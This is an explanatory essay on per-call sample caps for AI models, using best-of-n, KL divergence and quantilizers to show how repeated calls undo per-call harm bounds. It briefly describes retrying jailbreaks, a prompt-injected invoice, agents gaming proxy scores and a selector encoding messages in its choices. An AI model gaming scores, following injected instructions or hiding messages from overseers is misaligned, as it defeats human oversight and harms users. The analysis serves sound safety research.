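# Repeated querying and the limits of per-call sample caps on AI models

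## Per-call sample caps and selection outside the call

A per-call sample cap is a limit on how many candidate outputs an AI system generates and compares before it answers one request. The deployer, the company that runs the model and offers it to users, sets the limit. Picking the best of several candidates tends to give better answers than taking the only one. But every extra candidate takes computing time, and hard selection on an imperfect score can favour bad outputs that score well. A cap limits both problems, but only within the call. People ask again when they dislike an answer, software sends the same request many times, and attackers retry until an attempt succeeds. All of them are doing *downstream selection*, which means choosing among outputs that have already left the deployer's system.

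### Samples and why they differ

For a given prompt, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. The system picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the output is complete. A finished output is called a *sample*, or *draw*, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The *base distribution* is the set of probabilities for all the outputs the model could produce from that prompt, before anyone selects among them.

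A setting called temperature controls how random a model's output is. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* gives it a range from 0 to 2, with higher values making the output more random. At 0 the system always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

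The answers differed because a server processes many people's requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order in which the chips add up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum and, occasionally, a different token. When Thinking Machines switched to arithmetic routines whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds for a job on a smaller model that normally took 26.

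Commercial services do not promise this kind of repeatability. Anthropic warns customers that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0. OpenAI has deprecated its "seed" setting, which was meant to make outputs repeatable but came with the warning that "Determinism is not guaranteed". Some callers cannot reduce the randomness at all, because Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6, according to the programming tutorial site Real Python. Even a perfectly repeatable service would not prevent fresh draws, because a caller can change a word of the prompt and get a new base distribution to draw from.

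### Choosing among samples as optimization

In *best-of-n*, a system draws n samples for the same prompt, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. The *selector* is whatever decides which output to keep. Here it is a score, but it can also be a person or a program. Selection changes the distribution of outputs that people end up using without changing the model. In this sense, choosing among samples is a form of optimization, a search for the output that does best by some standard.

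Taking several samples and keeping the best can be a surprisingly strong way to improve a model's output. In a post on Goodhart's law (the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target), OpenAI compared two ways of improving WebGPT, an early model that browsed the web to answer questions. Taking the best of 64 samples beat training the model by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the model could browse many more websites over 64 attempts. Even taking the best of four gave a significant gain in human preference.

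Two quantities describe how far selection has moved the outputs. Write b(y) for the probability of an output y under the base distribution and q(y) for its probability after selection. The *density ratio* of y is q(y)/b(y), so a ratio of 3 means that selection has made this output three times likelier. The *KL divergence* is the average of the logarithm of that ratio, taken over outputs as they come out of the selection:

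KL = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / b(y) )

Logarithms here are natural, so the KL divergence is measured in nats. It is zero if selection changes nothing. OpenAI uses it to measure "how much optimization we have done" and gives a simple example. Suppose someone keeps drawing until an output lands in a particular set, and a single draw lands there one time in a thousand. The KL divergence is then log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

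Best-of-n has a ceiling on each quantity, and the ceilings hold whatever the score rewards:

- the density ratio of any output is at most n;
- the KL divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n.

The density-ratio ceiling follows from an expression for the best-of-n probabilities in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* by Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025). They also prove the KL ceiling, log n − (n−1)/n, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value. One of their examples shows why it isn't exact. There are only two possible outputs, both equally likely, and the score is higher for one of them. With n = 4, the worse output is selected only if all four draws produce it, which has a probability of 1/16, so the better output's probability rises from 1/2 to 15/16. Its density ratio is 1.875, well below the ceiling of 4, and the KL divergence is about 0.46 nats, where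 the formula gives 0.64. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, because the better output's probability cannot exceed 1. For long texts, where every particular output is very improbable, the formula is close to the true value as long as n is not too large.

The KL ceiling also grows slowly, from 0.64 nats for four samples to about 3.2 for 64. OpenAI calculates that reaching 10 nats would take around 60,000 samples. In settings such as summarization, the company could typically push reinforcement learning to about 10 nats before the quality it cared about began to fall. For rare and harmful outputs, though, the density ratio is more useful than KL divergence. KL divergence is an average, and an output that turns up once in ten thousand draws barely changes it, even if selection makes that output four times as likely.

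### What deployers control

The most direct control is the number of candidates per request. In Chat Completions, the older of OpenAI's two main interfaces for developers, the parameter n sets how many outputs the model generates for one prompt. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page lists a range of 1 to 128 for models that accept the parameter. Although a single request produces all the candidates, the caller receives and pays for every one and has to choose among them.

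OpenAI has been closing this route. Its newer models reject an explicit n, even n = 1, and Responses, the interface it recommends for new projects, has no such parameter and returns one generation. In its guide to switching interfaces, OpenAI tells developers who need several candidates to make separate requests. Google Cloud documents an optional setting, CandidateCount, for the number of candidates to generate, but in a forum post titled *Massive Regression*, a developer complained that preview versions of Gemini 3 returned an error for any count above one. The developer was building creative writing and brainstorming tools that generate many versions and select one, which now took many calls.

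OpenAI's guide does not present the change as a safety measure, and it would be an odd one. A developer who used to compare eight candidates from one request can still compare eight by sending eight requests, so the change increases the number of calls without reducing the amount of selection.

Coding agents, which write and edit software for a user, offer a closer match to a per-call cap. OpenAI's *Command line options*, a reference page for users of its coding agent Codex, lists an option that sets how many attempts the cloud version makes at a task. OpenAI describes the option as best-of-N and limits it to between one and four attempts, with a default of one. A single call is harder to define for agents than for chatbots, because one request to the Responses interface can start a loop in which the model uses several tools before it answers.

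Rate limits, unlike per-call sample caps, restrict how much a customer can ask for over time and don't constrain what happens inside each request. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, as of late November 2026, the standard tiers cap an organization at 4,000 to 13,000 requests a minute to Claude Opus 5.5 and at $500 to $200,000 of spending a month. Large customers can arrange to have no monthly cap. A single batch, submitted together for later processing, can hold 100,000 requests, more than the 60,000 draws that would take best-of-n to 10 nats. OpenAI also limits requests and tokens per minute or per day, and sets its limits at the organization and project level, "not user level". It advises developers who build on its models to set their own limits on individual users.

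A cap per call and a rate limit per account restrict different things. A cap of four prevents any single call from comparing more than four samples, but a customer can make as many calls as the account allows. A rate limit restricts the number of calls per minute, whether the customer sends 4,000 unrelated questions or the same question 4,000 times. Neither sets a limit on how many samples someone draws for one purpose, which is the number that matters when a person is searching for a particular output.

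### Selectors outside the call

Someone writing a wedding toast with a chatbot finds the first version stiff and presses "regenerate". After six versions, they keep the one with the best joke. This is best-of-n sampling with n = 6 and a human selector, although the deployer's system may have drawn only one sample per call.

Programs can do the same thing faster. A programmer can write a script that requests code from a model, tests it, and repeats the request if any test fails. The script can work through hundreds of versions overnight, and the programmer sees only the one that passed.

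Attackers can also retry requests to get harmful output. For example, a scammer might ask a chatbot for a convincing fake message from a bank, to trick its customers out of their passwords. If the chatbot refuses, the scammer can send the request again, perhaps with new wording, until one reply contains the message. The refusals matter little because the scammer needs only one success. Getting a model to do what its safety training should prevent is called jailbreaking, and Beirami and colleagues note that other researchers have used best-of-n itself as an effective method for it.

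We can compare these cases using one set of numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A deployer caps each call at n = 4 samples. For a certain prompt, the *base rate* p, the probability that a single sample is of the harmful kind, is 1 in 10,000. A user makes m = 50 calls with that prompt, all for the same purpose, and uses the full cap each time, so the total number of samples is N = n × m = 200. We assume that the samples are independent and have the same base rate.

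Within any one of those calls, a density ratio of at most 4 keeps the probability of a harmful output at or below 4 in 10,000, whatever the score rewards. The cap alone does not bound the probability across all 50 calls, because it does not limit the number of calls. A user who kept calling until a harmful output appeared, however many calls it took, would apply log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, of selection, compared with at most 0.64 nats for one call. Over 50 calls, the user chooses among 50 outputs if each call returns only the one that the deployer's score picks from four, and among 200 if each call returns all four.

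Deployers can cap the number of samples per call, but users, programs and attackers can also select among outputs from many calls. There are four views on whether the cap still limits the total amount of selection. They are partly reconstructed from separate literatures on sampling, attacks and misuse monitoring, because people have not argued the question out in a single debate. The first view is that the cap gives a real guarantee, because selection within a call capped at n samples can't make any output more than n times as likely as it would be from the model alone. The second is that repeated calls undo this guarantee, since 50 calls capped at four samples each allow much the same search as one call capped at 200. The third is that the cap should apply to the total number of samples across all of a user's calls. The fourth is that counting samples is the wrong approach, and that deployers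 should make harmful outputs so improbable that no realistic number of attempts will produce one.

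## The case that a per-call cap gives a real guarantee

The first view combines a few lines of probability theory with a 2015 proposal for AI systems that deliberately do not choose the best option they can find. These results were developed to choose outputs well or to limit an optimizer, not to defend a deployer's cap.

### The bound for a single call

Suppose a system draws n independent samples for one prompt, each with probability p of being harmful, and then outputs one of them. The choice can depend on a good score, a broken score, a coin toss or a person who wants the harmful output. Because the output must be one of the n samples, it can be harmful only if at least one of them is.

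A single draw is harmless with probability 1 − p, and all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. At least one is therefore harmful with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, and no rule can do worse than that. The chance that at least one of several events happens is also never greater than the sum of their separate chances, which gives a simpler ceiling:

probability of a harmful pick ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np

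With n = 4 and p = 1 in 10,000, the two ceilings are almost the same, at 3.9994 and 4 in 10,000. They differ more when harm is common. If p is 1 in 10 and n is 16, the first ceiling is 81%, while np is 1.6, which is useless as a limit on a probability. The advantage of np is that it does not require independence. Even if the draws tend to go wrong together, the sum of their separate chances is still an upper limit.

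The rule determines how far the real risk lies below the ceiling. If the score ranks every harmful output above every harmless one, the risk equals the ceiling. If the rule picks at random, the risk is p. If the score always ranks harmful outputs last, the risk falls to p^n, because the system returns a harmful output only if all n draws are harmful. Errors in the score can change the risk greatly, but they can't push it past the ceiling.

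The same argument applies to a single output instead of the whole harmful class, and it limits the density ratio to n. The exact formula from Beirami and colleagues shows when an output gets close to that limit. If F is the chance that a fresh draw scores no higher than the output y, and F⁻ is the chance that it scores strictly lower, then best-of-n returns y with probability F^n − (F⁻)^n. For the top-scoring output, F is 1 and F⁻ is 1 − b(y), so the probability is 1 − (1 − b(y))^n, which is close to n·b(y) if the output is rare. An output in the middle of the ranking becomes less likely than it is in a single draw.

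The formula assumes finitely many outputs, no two of which have the same score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved the KL ceiling under weaker assumptions that allow ties, and derived ceilings for several other measures of distance, including total variation. Total variation is the largest change that selection can make to the probability of any class of outputs. For n = 4 it is at most 47 percentage points, in the case where selection raises a class with a base rate of about 37% to about 84%.

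Harm also comes in degrees, so we can give each output a harm score, with zero meaning harmless. The score of the selected output is at most the total score of all n draws, because no score is negative. On average, that total is n times the score of a single draw, so selecting from n samples raises the expected harm at most n-fold. The deployer does not need to know the scores, because the argument holds for every non-negative score at once, including scores for harms that nobody has thought of. The argument limits only harm, and selection may also reduce benefits.

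### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent with the same kind of limit. According to *New paper*, MIRI's post announcing the work, Taylor was looking for an alternative to agents that maximize expected utility, which always take the option with the highest expected score. Such an agent can do great damage if the score leaves out something people care about. The post's example is an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

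Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from that fraction according to the base probabilities. (This q is a single number, unlike q(y), the probability of an output after selection.) A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer.

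The cost bound follows from the definition. A q-quantilizer gives actions below the cutoff zero probability and multiplies the probability of those above it by 1/q. An action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability, which is at most 1/q times its original share. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected value of any non-negative cost rises by at most a factor of 1/q. The expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution for a 0.1-quantilizer, and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

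If we set q = 1/n, the quantilizer and best-of-n have the same worst-case ratio, n. They distribute the extra probability differently, though. With q = 1/16, every output that the quantilizer can return is 16 times as likely as before. Best-of-16 only comes close to that factor at the very top of the ranking, and about 36% of its picks come from below the top sixteenth. Its average logarithm is therefore lower:

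| n | Quantilizer's KL divergence, with q = 1/n | Ceiling on best-of-n's KL divergence | Quantilizer's win rate | Ceiling on best-of-n's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 nats | 0.64 nats | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| 16 | 2.77 nats | 1.84 nats | 96.9% | 94.1% |
| 64 | 4.16 nats | 3.17 nats | 99.2% | 98.5% |

The win rate is the chance that the selected output scores higher than one fresh draw from the base distribution. Beirami and colleagues give n/(n+1) as the ceiling for best-of-n. The quantilizer's win rate is 1 − 1/(2n), assuming that single outputs are too improbable for ties to matter. The quantilizer scores better at the same worst-case ratio, and Taylor proved that no strategy with that ratio can beat it. Someone who cared more about KL divergence than about the worst case would prefer best-of-n at the same n.

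LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build, but an approximate version is easy to make with a language model. The system could draw 160 samples and pick one at random from the ten that score highest. If p is the chance that a single draw is harmful, the overall risk is at most 160 × p × 1/10, or 16p, because each harmful draw has at most a 1 in 10 chance of being picked. Best-of-16 has the same ceiling and uses a tenth as many samples.

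A cap on samples is one way to get the guarantee, but there are others. In plain best-of-n, n is the only setting, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as the way to trade a higher score against more KL divergence. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that a larger n finds better outputs but moves the choice further from the base distribution. Their own algorithm controls these two effects separately. It accepts or rejects each sample with a probability that depends on its score, and a second setting limits the density ratio however many samples the system draws.

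Another version of the cost theorem includes the gains from selection. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits true performance into the part that the score measures and a hidden part. Suppose the hidden part can only do harm, and lowers true performance by k on average under the base distribution. The quantilizer's expected true performance is then at least its expected score minus k/q. With k = 0.01 and q = 1/16, the expected hidden loss is at most 0.16, compared with 0.01 under the base distribution, so selection improves expected true performance if it raises the expected score by more than 0.15. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation (q = 1) has a guarantee.

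Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score was a poor stand-in for the real aim. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward, but the score rewarded it for leaning forward. In all three tasks, agents trained to maximize the score gamed it and did worse on the real aim than the quantilizers did. A 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game. Pinball was the only task in which the hidden part could only do harm, as the theorem requires. These quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes. A system that actually draws n samples and returns one of them avoids this approximation.

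### Committed actions and discardable outputs

The n-fold limit applies in full when the deployer's own code carries out the chosen output and nobody outside can discard the result and try again. For example, an agent that pays a company's invoices might draft four payment orders for each invoice. One is chosen by score, the deployer's code sends it to the bank, and the other three are discarded. If one draft in 10,000 would send $20,000 to the wrong account, the average loss is $2 per invoice without selection and at most $8 with it. A fraudster who wants the wrong payment can't reject a correct one and ask for another, because the money has already gone to the supplier.

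A chatbot that writes emails could have the same cap of four. The cap applies to each reply, but a reply is only a proposal, so the user can delete it and ask again.

Whether an output is committed depends on more than the type of product. A coding agent's patch is discardable until someone merges it into the live software, and a hotel booking is discardable as long as the customer can cancel for free. Retries inside the deployer's own system also raise the ceiling. If the bank rejects a payment order and the agent automatically drafts another four, the system has drawn eight samples for one payment, and the ceiling is 8p. A deployer can claim a factor of four only if the cap includes those retries.

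The losing samples also have to be harmless while the system is comparing them. This is easy to arrange for text, but an agent's sample may be a whole attempt at a task, with commands that run along the way. If four attempts run in sealed copies of a company's database, the deployer can delete three of them without harm. But if all four can change the live database, the expected harm is four times that of a single attempt, assuming the harms add up. This is true even if nobody compares the results, and choosing among them with a perfect score would not reduce the harm.

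Harm accumulates in the same way when an agent acts repeatedly. Without any selection, an agent that makes a wrong payment on 1 in 10,000 invoices will make one on average over 10,000 invoices, and has a 63% chance of making at least one. With four drafts per invoice, the average is at most four wrong payments. The cap still guarantees that the average total harm is at most four times what the base model would have caused by doing the same work, but that total grows with the amount of work. The comparison assumes that the harms from separate actions add up, and MIRI notes that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games.

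### The bounded-output objection

Some critics think quantilizers are much less of an advance than they appear. They argue that a quantilizer with fraction q is about as strong as a perfect optimizer (an agent that always finds the best strategy open to it) whose output is limited to log2(1/q) bits. Each bit doubles the number of possible outputs, so q = 1/16 corresponds to 4 bits and a q of one in a million to about 20. If the two are nearly equivalent, quantilizing is another form of an older proposal to control a powerful AI by narrowing the channel through which it can act. The critics add that researchers at MIRI had already considered that proposal and were generally not satisfied with it.

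The first half of the argument shows that a quantilizer can match the limited optimizer. Suppose the base distribution produces strategies by writing out random bits, and a strategy can end early so that later bits don't matter. A k-bit strategy then turns up about once in 2^k draws. So the best k-bit strategy, together with everything that scores at least as well, makes up at least about 1/2^k of the distribution. A quantilizer that keeps only the top 1/2^k therefore cannot return anything worse than that strategy.

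The second half shows that the limited optimizer can match the quantilizer. A fixed pseudorandom procedure, whose output looks random but is always the same, can generate a numbered list of strategies from the base distribution. On average, one in every 1/q strategies on the list belongs to the top fraction q, and the optimizer can name one of these by outputting its number. For q = 1/16, a list of 64 strategies has a 98% chance of including at least one from the top sixteenth, and a number from 1 to 64 takes 6 bits. That is two bits more than log2(16) = 4, and the difference stays about the same however small q becomes.

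In a capped call, once the system has its n samples, the selector contributes only a number from 1 to n, which is at most log2(n) bits. With a cap of four, even a superintelligent selector contributes no more than two bits per call.

A defender of caps can accept the equivalence and still keep the guarantee, because the equivalence is about how well each agent can achieve a goal, while the guarantee is about unintended harm. Four bits of output can be very dangerous if they choose among sixteen switches and one of the switches opens a dam. The danger depends on what the options are, which we can't infer from the number of bits. In best-of-16, the selector can choose the worst option, but only from sixteen drafts written by the base model, each of which has only a probability p of being harmful.

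The first half of the argument also depends on using random programs as the base distribution. Most random programs are useless, so a quantilizer would need an extremely small q to find a good one, and a bound of 1/q would give no protection. A trained model is a much better starting point. If it gets a payment order right half the time, four drafts include at least one correct order with probability 15/16, and the bound on harm is still only a factor of four.

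The objection is more serious for anyone who hopes to get extraordinary results this way. If only one draft in a million contains a solution, a system needs around a million draws to find it, and the ceiling on unintended harm also rises a million-fold. A small cap gives a strong guarantee because it keeps the system close to what the base model would have done. That may be enough for paying invoices, but probably not for a research problem that the model almost never solves.

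### Whether the base distribution is acceptable

Every limit in this argument is a multiple of a probability under the base distribution, so the guarantee is useful only if the base distribution is itself acceptable. If one sample in 10,000 is harmful, a cap of four samples limits the chance of a harmful pick to 4 in 10,000, which may be tolerable. If one sample in ten is harmful, the same cap allows a harmful pick up to 34% of the time.

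Ordinary behaviour can also have larger expected losses than its average result suggests, because gains can cancel them out. MIRI mentions that quantilizers have a weakness when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose a trading agent's usual trades each gain or lose $1,000 with equal probability. The average result is zero, so the trades look safe. But if the score favours the losing trades, best-of-2 picks a loser three times in four, and the agent loses $500 per trade on average. The bound still holds, because the losses alone averaged $500 per trade under the base distribution and rose to $750, which is less than double. The gains that used to cancel them fell from $500 to $250.

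The base distribution also depends on the prompt. In a forum comment, Carey argues that language models can be seen as quantilizers of human text, but with very weak guarantees. The fraction q is then the probability that a person would have written the prompt. If a prompt would appear once in a million pieces of human writing, the model's replies to it may be up to a million times more likely than in human text as a whole. A cap of four allows up to four times whatever risk the prompt has already created.

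A deployer has more control over this in the invoice agent than in a chatbot because the deployer writes the instructions, but the invoices come from outside. If a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice to use a different account, and half of the model's drafts follow it, p for that call is 1/2. If the scoring doesn't detect the changed account, the wrong payment could go through up to 94% of the time, even with the cap of four.

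## The case that repeated calls undo the guarantee

The second view is that the n-fold limit means little once a user can throw a result away and call again.

Authors rarely state this view outright, but it appears in research on copyright. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) introduced a standard called near access-freeness, which compares a model with a "safe" one that never had access to a particular work. In the strictest version, for any prompt, the model may be at most a fixed number of times as likely as the safe one to produce any given output. This limits the density ratio, with the safe model as the base distribution. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) objects that the standard can protect against a single prompt but "makes no guarantees against many prompts". A cap on samples gives a limit of the same form, so it is open to the same objection.

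### Fifty calls of four and one call of 200

Suppose the deployer's system keeps the best of n samples in each call, and the user keeps the best of m replies by the same ranking. Take any output y, and let F again be the chance that a fresh draw scores no higher than y. A call returns something no better than y only if all n of its draws score no higher, which has probability F^n. The user ends up with something no better than y only if this happens in all m calls:

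(F^n)^m = F^(nm)

For each y, one call with nm draws would give the same probability, so the two procedures produce exactly the same distribution of final outputs.

Beirami and colleagues represent each sample by its place in the ranking, a random number between 0 and 1. Best-of-n keeps the largest of n such numbers. If 50 calls each keep the largest of four numbers, the largest of those 50 is also the largest of all 200.

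Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, built a training method on this fact. They train a model to imitate its own best-of-2 outputs, apply best-of-2 to the trained model, and repeat. If every imitation were perfect, a single draw from the model after ten rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024 from the original model. A user who can train a model on the replies from a capped service could compound selection the same way. The best of 200 draws from a perfect copy of the best-of-200 distribution would be equivalent to best-of-40,000 from the original model, although real training may copy rare outputs badly.

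Deployers and users often want different things, and the exact equivalence fails if their rankings differ. But the ceiling on harm does not depend on the rankings. The argument for a single call also applies to all nm samples together, so the probability of a harmful final output is at most nmp. If the user rewords the prompt between calls, each wording has its own base rate, and the ceiling is n times the sum of those rates. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) gives the corresponding ceiling for users who choose each query based on earlier replies.

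The deployer sets n and the user sets m, so the cap alone puts no ceiling on their product. With a cap of four and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the numbers are:

| Calls | Total draws | Ceiling on KL divergence | Highest chance of a harmful final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 nats | 0.04% |
| 50 | 200 | 4.30 nats | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 7.29 nats | 33% |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 9.60 nats | 98% |

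The last column applies to a user who wants the harmful output and recognizes it, when each call returns all four samples or the deployer's score ranks harmful outputs first. If each call returns one sample and the score is unrelated to harm, the user gets one chance per call instead of four, and the probability of getting a harmful output is 0.5% after 50 calls and 63% after 10,000. A score that reliably ranks harmful outputs last would make this probability much lower.

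An ordinary user might read 200 versions of a wedding toast and keep the funniest, without looking for harmful ones. If funny versions are no more likely than others to be harmful, the one they keep has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the same as a single draw.

Ten thousand calls is not many for a determined searcher. A program sending 4,000 requests a minute would make them in two and a half minutes, if the account's rate and spending limits allowed it. On average, the first harmful sample would appear after 10,000 draws, or about 2,500 calls.

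Repetition matters much less when the base rate is extremely low. Vijayavallabh considers 50-token extracts from copyrighted books and a model that has never seen those books. Such a model would produce the median extract by chance about once in 10^69 attempts. With 64 draws per query, the probability that at least one reply contains the extract is still below 10^−60 after 10,000 queries.

Most kinds of harm can take many forms, so few deployers can calculate a base rate in this way, and the rest have to estimate it by sampling. If T test samples contain no harmful output, the base rate is at most about 3/T, with 95% confidence. To keep the ceiling on the probability of harmful output below 1% for one call with four draws, a deployer therefore needs 1,200 clean samples for each prompt it tests. It needs 60,000 for 50 calls with the same prompt, and 12 million for 10,000 calls.

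### Lowering the cap

A deployer worried by these figures might cut the cap from four samples to one. A user who sees every sample then needs 200 calls instead of 50 to reach a 2% chance of a harmful output, and 40,000 instead of 10,000 to reach 98%. At 4,000 calls a minute, reaching 98% takes ten minutes instead of two and a half.

The cost may rise proportionally less than the number of calls. If the service charges for every sample it generates, 200 samples cost the same in either case. The user has to send the prompt four times as often, which is expensive for a long document but adds very little for a single sentence. The deployer can make this reduction only once, because a call has to return at least one sample.

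If each call returns only one sample, chosen by a score unrelated to harm, lowering the cap doesn't slow a user who calls repeatedly in search of a harmful output. That user gets one useful chance per call either way. People who call once and accept the answer do lose quality, because best-of-4 can beat a fresh draw up to 80% of the time by the deployer's own score, compared with only half the time for a single draw.

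### The reply from KL divergence

In the table, the number of calls rises 10,000-fold while the KL ceiling rises from 0.64 to 9.60 nats. Each doubling of the total adds about 0.7 nats. OpenAI concludes from this slow growth that best-of-n is "only suitable for applying a small amount of optimization". The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes a similar point about quantilizers, which need many samples to add a few bits of optimization. Its author expects that training a bigger model for longer would usually be a better use of resources.

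A defender of per-call caps could borrow this argument, though neither source uses it for that purpose. Selecting among even 10,000 calls applies less optimization than the roughly 10 nats that OpenAI could typically reach by reinforcement learning before quality began to fall. If selection across calls is this weak, perhaps a deployer can ignore it.

But those 10,000 calls also give a 98% chance of the harmful output. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while a rare output becomes far more likely. Suppose a user makes 50 calls, sees all 200 samples, and keeps a harmful one if there is one. Otherwise the user keeps the first sample. The probability of harm rises from 0.01% to 1.98%, a factor of 198. The KL divergence is

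0.0198 × log 198 + 0.9802 × log(0.9802/0.9999) ≈ 0.09 nats

This is well below the 0.64 nats that a single capped call can apply when used to find good jokes. The harmful outputs have a large ratio but only 2% of the weight in the average. In the other 98% of cases, the user takes an ordinary sample, which adds almost nothing.

A safety limit on KL divergence can still allow a large increase in harmful outputs. For example, a system could return harmful outputs 10% of the time, when the base rate is 1 in 10,000, and otherwise follow the base distribution. Its KL divergence from the base would be only 0.60 nats, so it would pass a limit of 0.64. Best-of-4 cannot cause an increase this large, because its density ratio is at most 4.

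Vijayavallabh states the general rule in terms of an event's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a surprisal of 9.2 nats, so a limit of 9.2 nats or more, on either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the density ratio, allows it to happen every time. Below that threshold, the density-ratio limit is stricter. For a very rare event with original probability p, a KL limit of half the surprisal still allows the event about half the time, while a density-ratio limit of the same size allows it only with probability √p, which is 1% in this example.

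For copyrighted text, a KL limit can give much weaker protection than a worst-case limit of the same size. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a method that keeps a model's output close to that of a safe model, mainly using KL divergence to measure the distance. It argues that a worst-case limit would be too restrictive, because courts have looked for substantial similarity between works instead of a single suspicious token, but it also gives a version with such a limit. Vijayavallabh tested the KL version against 758 protected passages, in which the median 50-token extract had a surprisal of 159.8 nats. A budget of 100 nats for a 200-token reply did not rule out a 63% chance of reproducing that extract. The budget used in *Anchored Decoding* was 600 nats, which did not rule out reproducing it every time. A worst-case (density-ratio) limit of 100 nats would have kept the probability below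 about 10^−25.

KL divergence is a better guide to harms that are spread across ordinary outputs, such as flattery or padding. Mroueh proves that if extreme values of a quantity are no more common than in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, selection can raise its average by at most σ·√(2·KL). With a cap of four, one call can make outputs more flattering by at most 1.1 standard deviations on average, and ten thousand calls by at most 4.4. The reply is right for this kind of harm, since a huge increase in draws produces a modest change.

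The bell-curve condition excludes harms that are usually zero and occasionally vast. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies a related problem in training, where a model's score is its true quality plus an error. If extreme errors are common enough, a model can have a very high average score and a tiny KL divergence without being any better, because a few of its outputs have enormous errors. The paper presents this as one possible result of training and notes that a bounded score prevents it. An outside selector looking for a rare disaster can exploit the same effect, since a small increase in the disaster's frequency can add a great deal of harm on average.

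Neither measure matters much if the worst possible loss is small. Carey shows that when hidden losses cannot exceed c, the option with the highest score is guaranteed to do no worse than its score minus c, however rare it was under the base distribution. A bad joke in a wedding toast is a loss of this kind, so the user can compare as many versions as they like. For instructions that could help someone cause a serious accident, the density ratio is the measure that matters, and its upper bound rises in proportion to the number of draws.

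### Harm spread over several replies

The ceiling of nmp covers only harm contained in a single reply, but a user can also combine replies that are harmless separately. For example, three calls might produce a function that lists the files on a computer, a function that encrypts a file, and a note demanding payment. Together these are the beginnings of ransomware, software that locks people's files until they pay.

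The factors from separate calls multiply over the full record of a conversation. Each call can make its reply up to n times as likely, so m calls can make a particular sequence of replies up to n^m times as likely. With n = 4 and m = 50, this is about 10^30, compared with a factor of 200 for any single reply. In logarithms, Vijayavallabh's limit for the whole record is m·log n. With 64 draws per query, this limit stays below the surprisal of the median 50-token extract for only 38 queries. To reach the limit, the score would have to help the user, for example by encoding a message in the pattern of its choices.

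Quantilizers have the same difficulty, which helps explain why MIRI warns about repeated games. Suppose an agent plays two games, and its score in each is a number it picks between 0 and 1. The base distribution is uniform. A quantilizer with q = 1/8, applied to each game separately, always picks two numbers above 0.875. Under the base distribution, this happens with probability 1/64, so a harm that occurs only when both numbers are that high becomes 64 times as likely. If the agent instead ranked pairs by their total and sampled from the top eighth, no pair would become more than eight times as likely.

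The gap widens with more rounds. A trading program might buy or sell one share every minute, with a coin toss as the base distribution. Someone else's computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes runs the record as software. No single trade can become more than twice as likely as under the coin toss, but by choosing its trades the program could still write any software that fits in a million bits.

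If the cost of each round does not depend on what happened in the others, the costs add up, as they do for the invoice agent. The expected total then rises by at most a factor of 1/q however many rounds there are, so there is no need to multiply the factors.

Vanessa Kosoy's extension of quantilization applies this idea to longer sequences, in which each action changes the situation that the agent faces next. Every situation carries a fixed but unknown penalty, and the total cost is a weighted sum of the penalties for the situations that the agent passes through. The theory compares the agent with a trusted reference policy, such as a person's usual behaviour. For each situation, it divides the share of time that the agent spends there by the share that the reference policy would spend. If R is the largest of these ratios, the agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

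expected reward − η·R

where η sets how much weight the unknown penalties get. R plays the part of the density ratio, and it applies to the whole run instead of growing with each step. If the reference policy spends 1 in 10,000 of its time in some dangerous situation and R is 4, the agent spends at most 4 in 10,000 there. A computer can also find the best policy efficiently.

A user who searches for one output breaks the assumption that each reply does damage independently of the others. The 50th reply does damage only if the user chooses it, and that depends on the other 49. Adding up the damage each reply could do still gives a valid upper bound, because the one chosen reply cannot do more damage than all the replies could do together. For a single harmful output, that bound is the familiar nmp.

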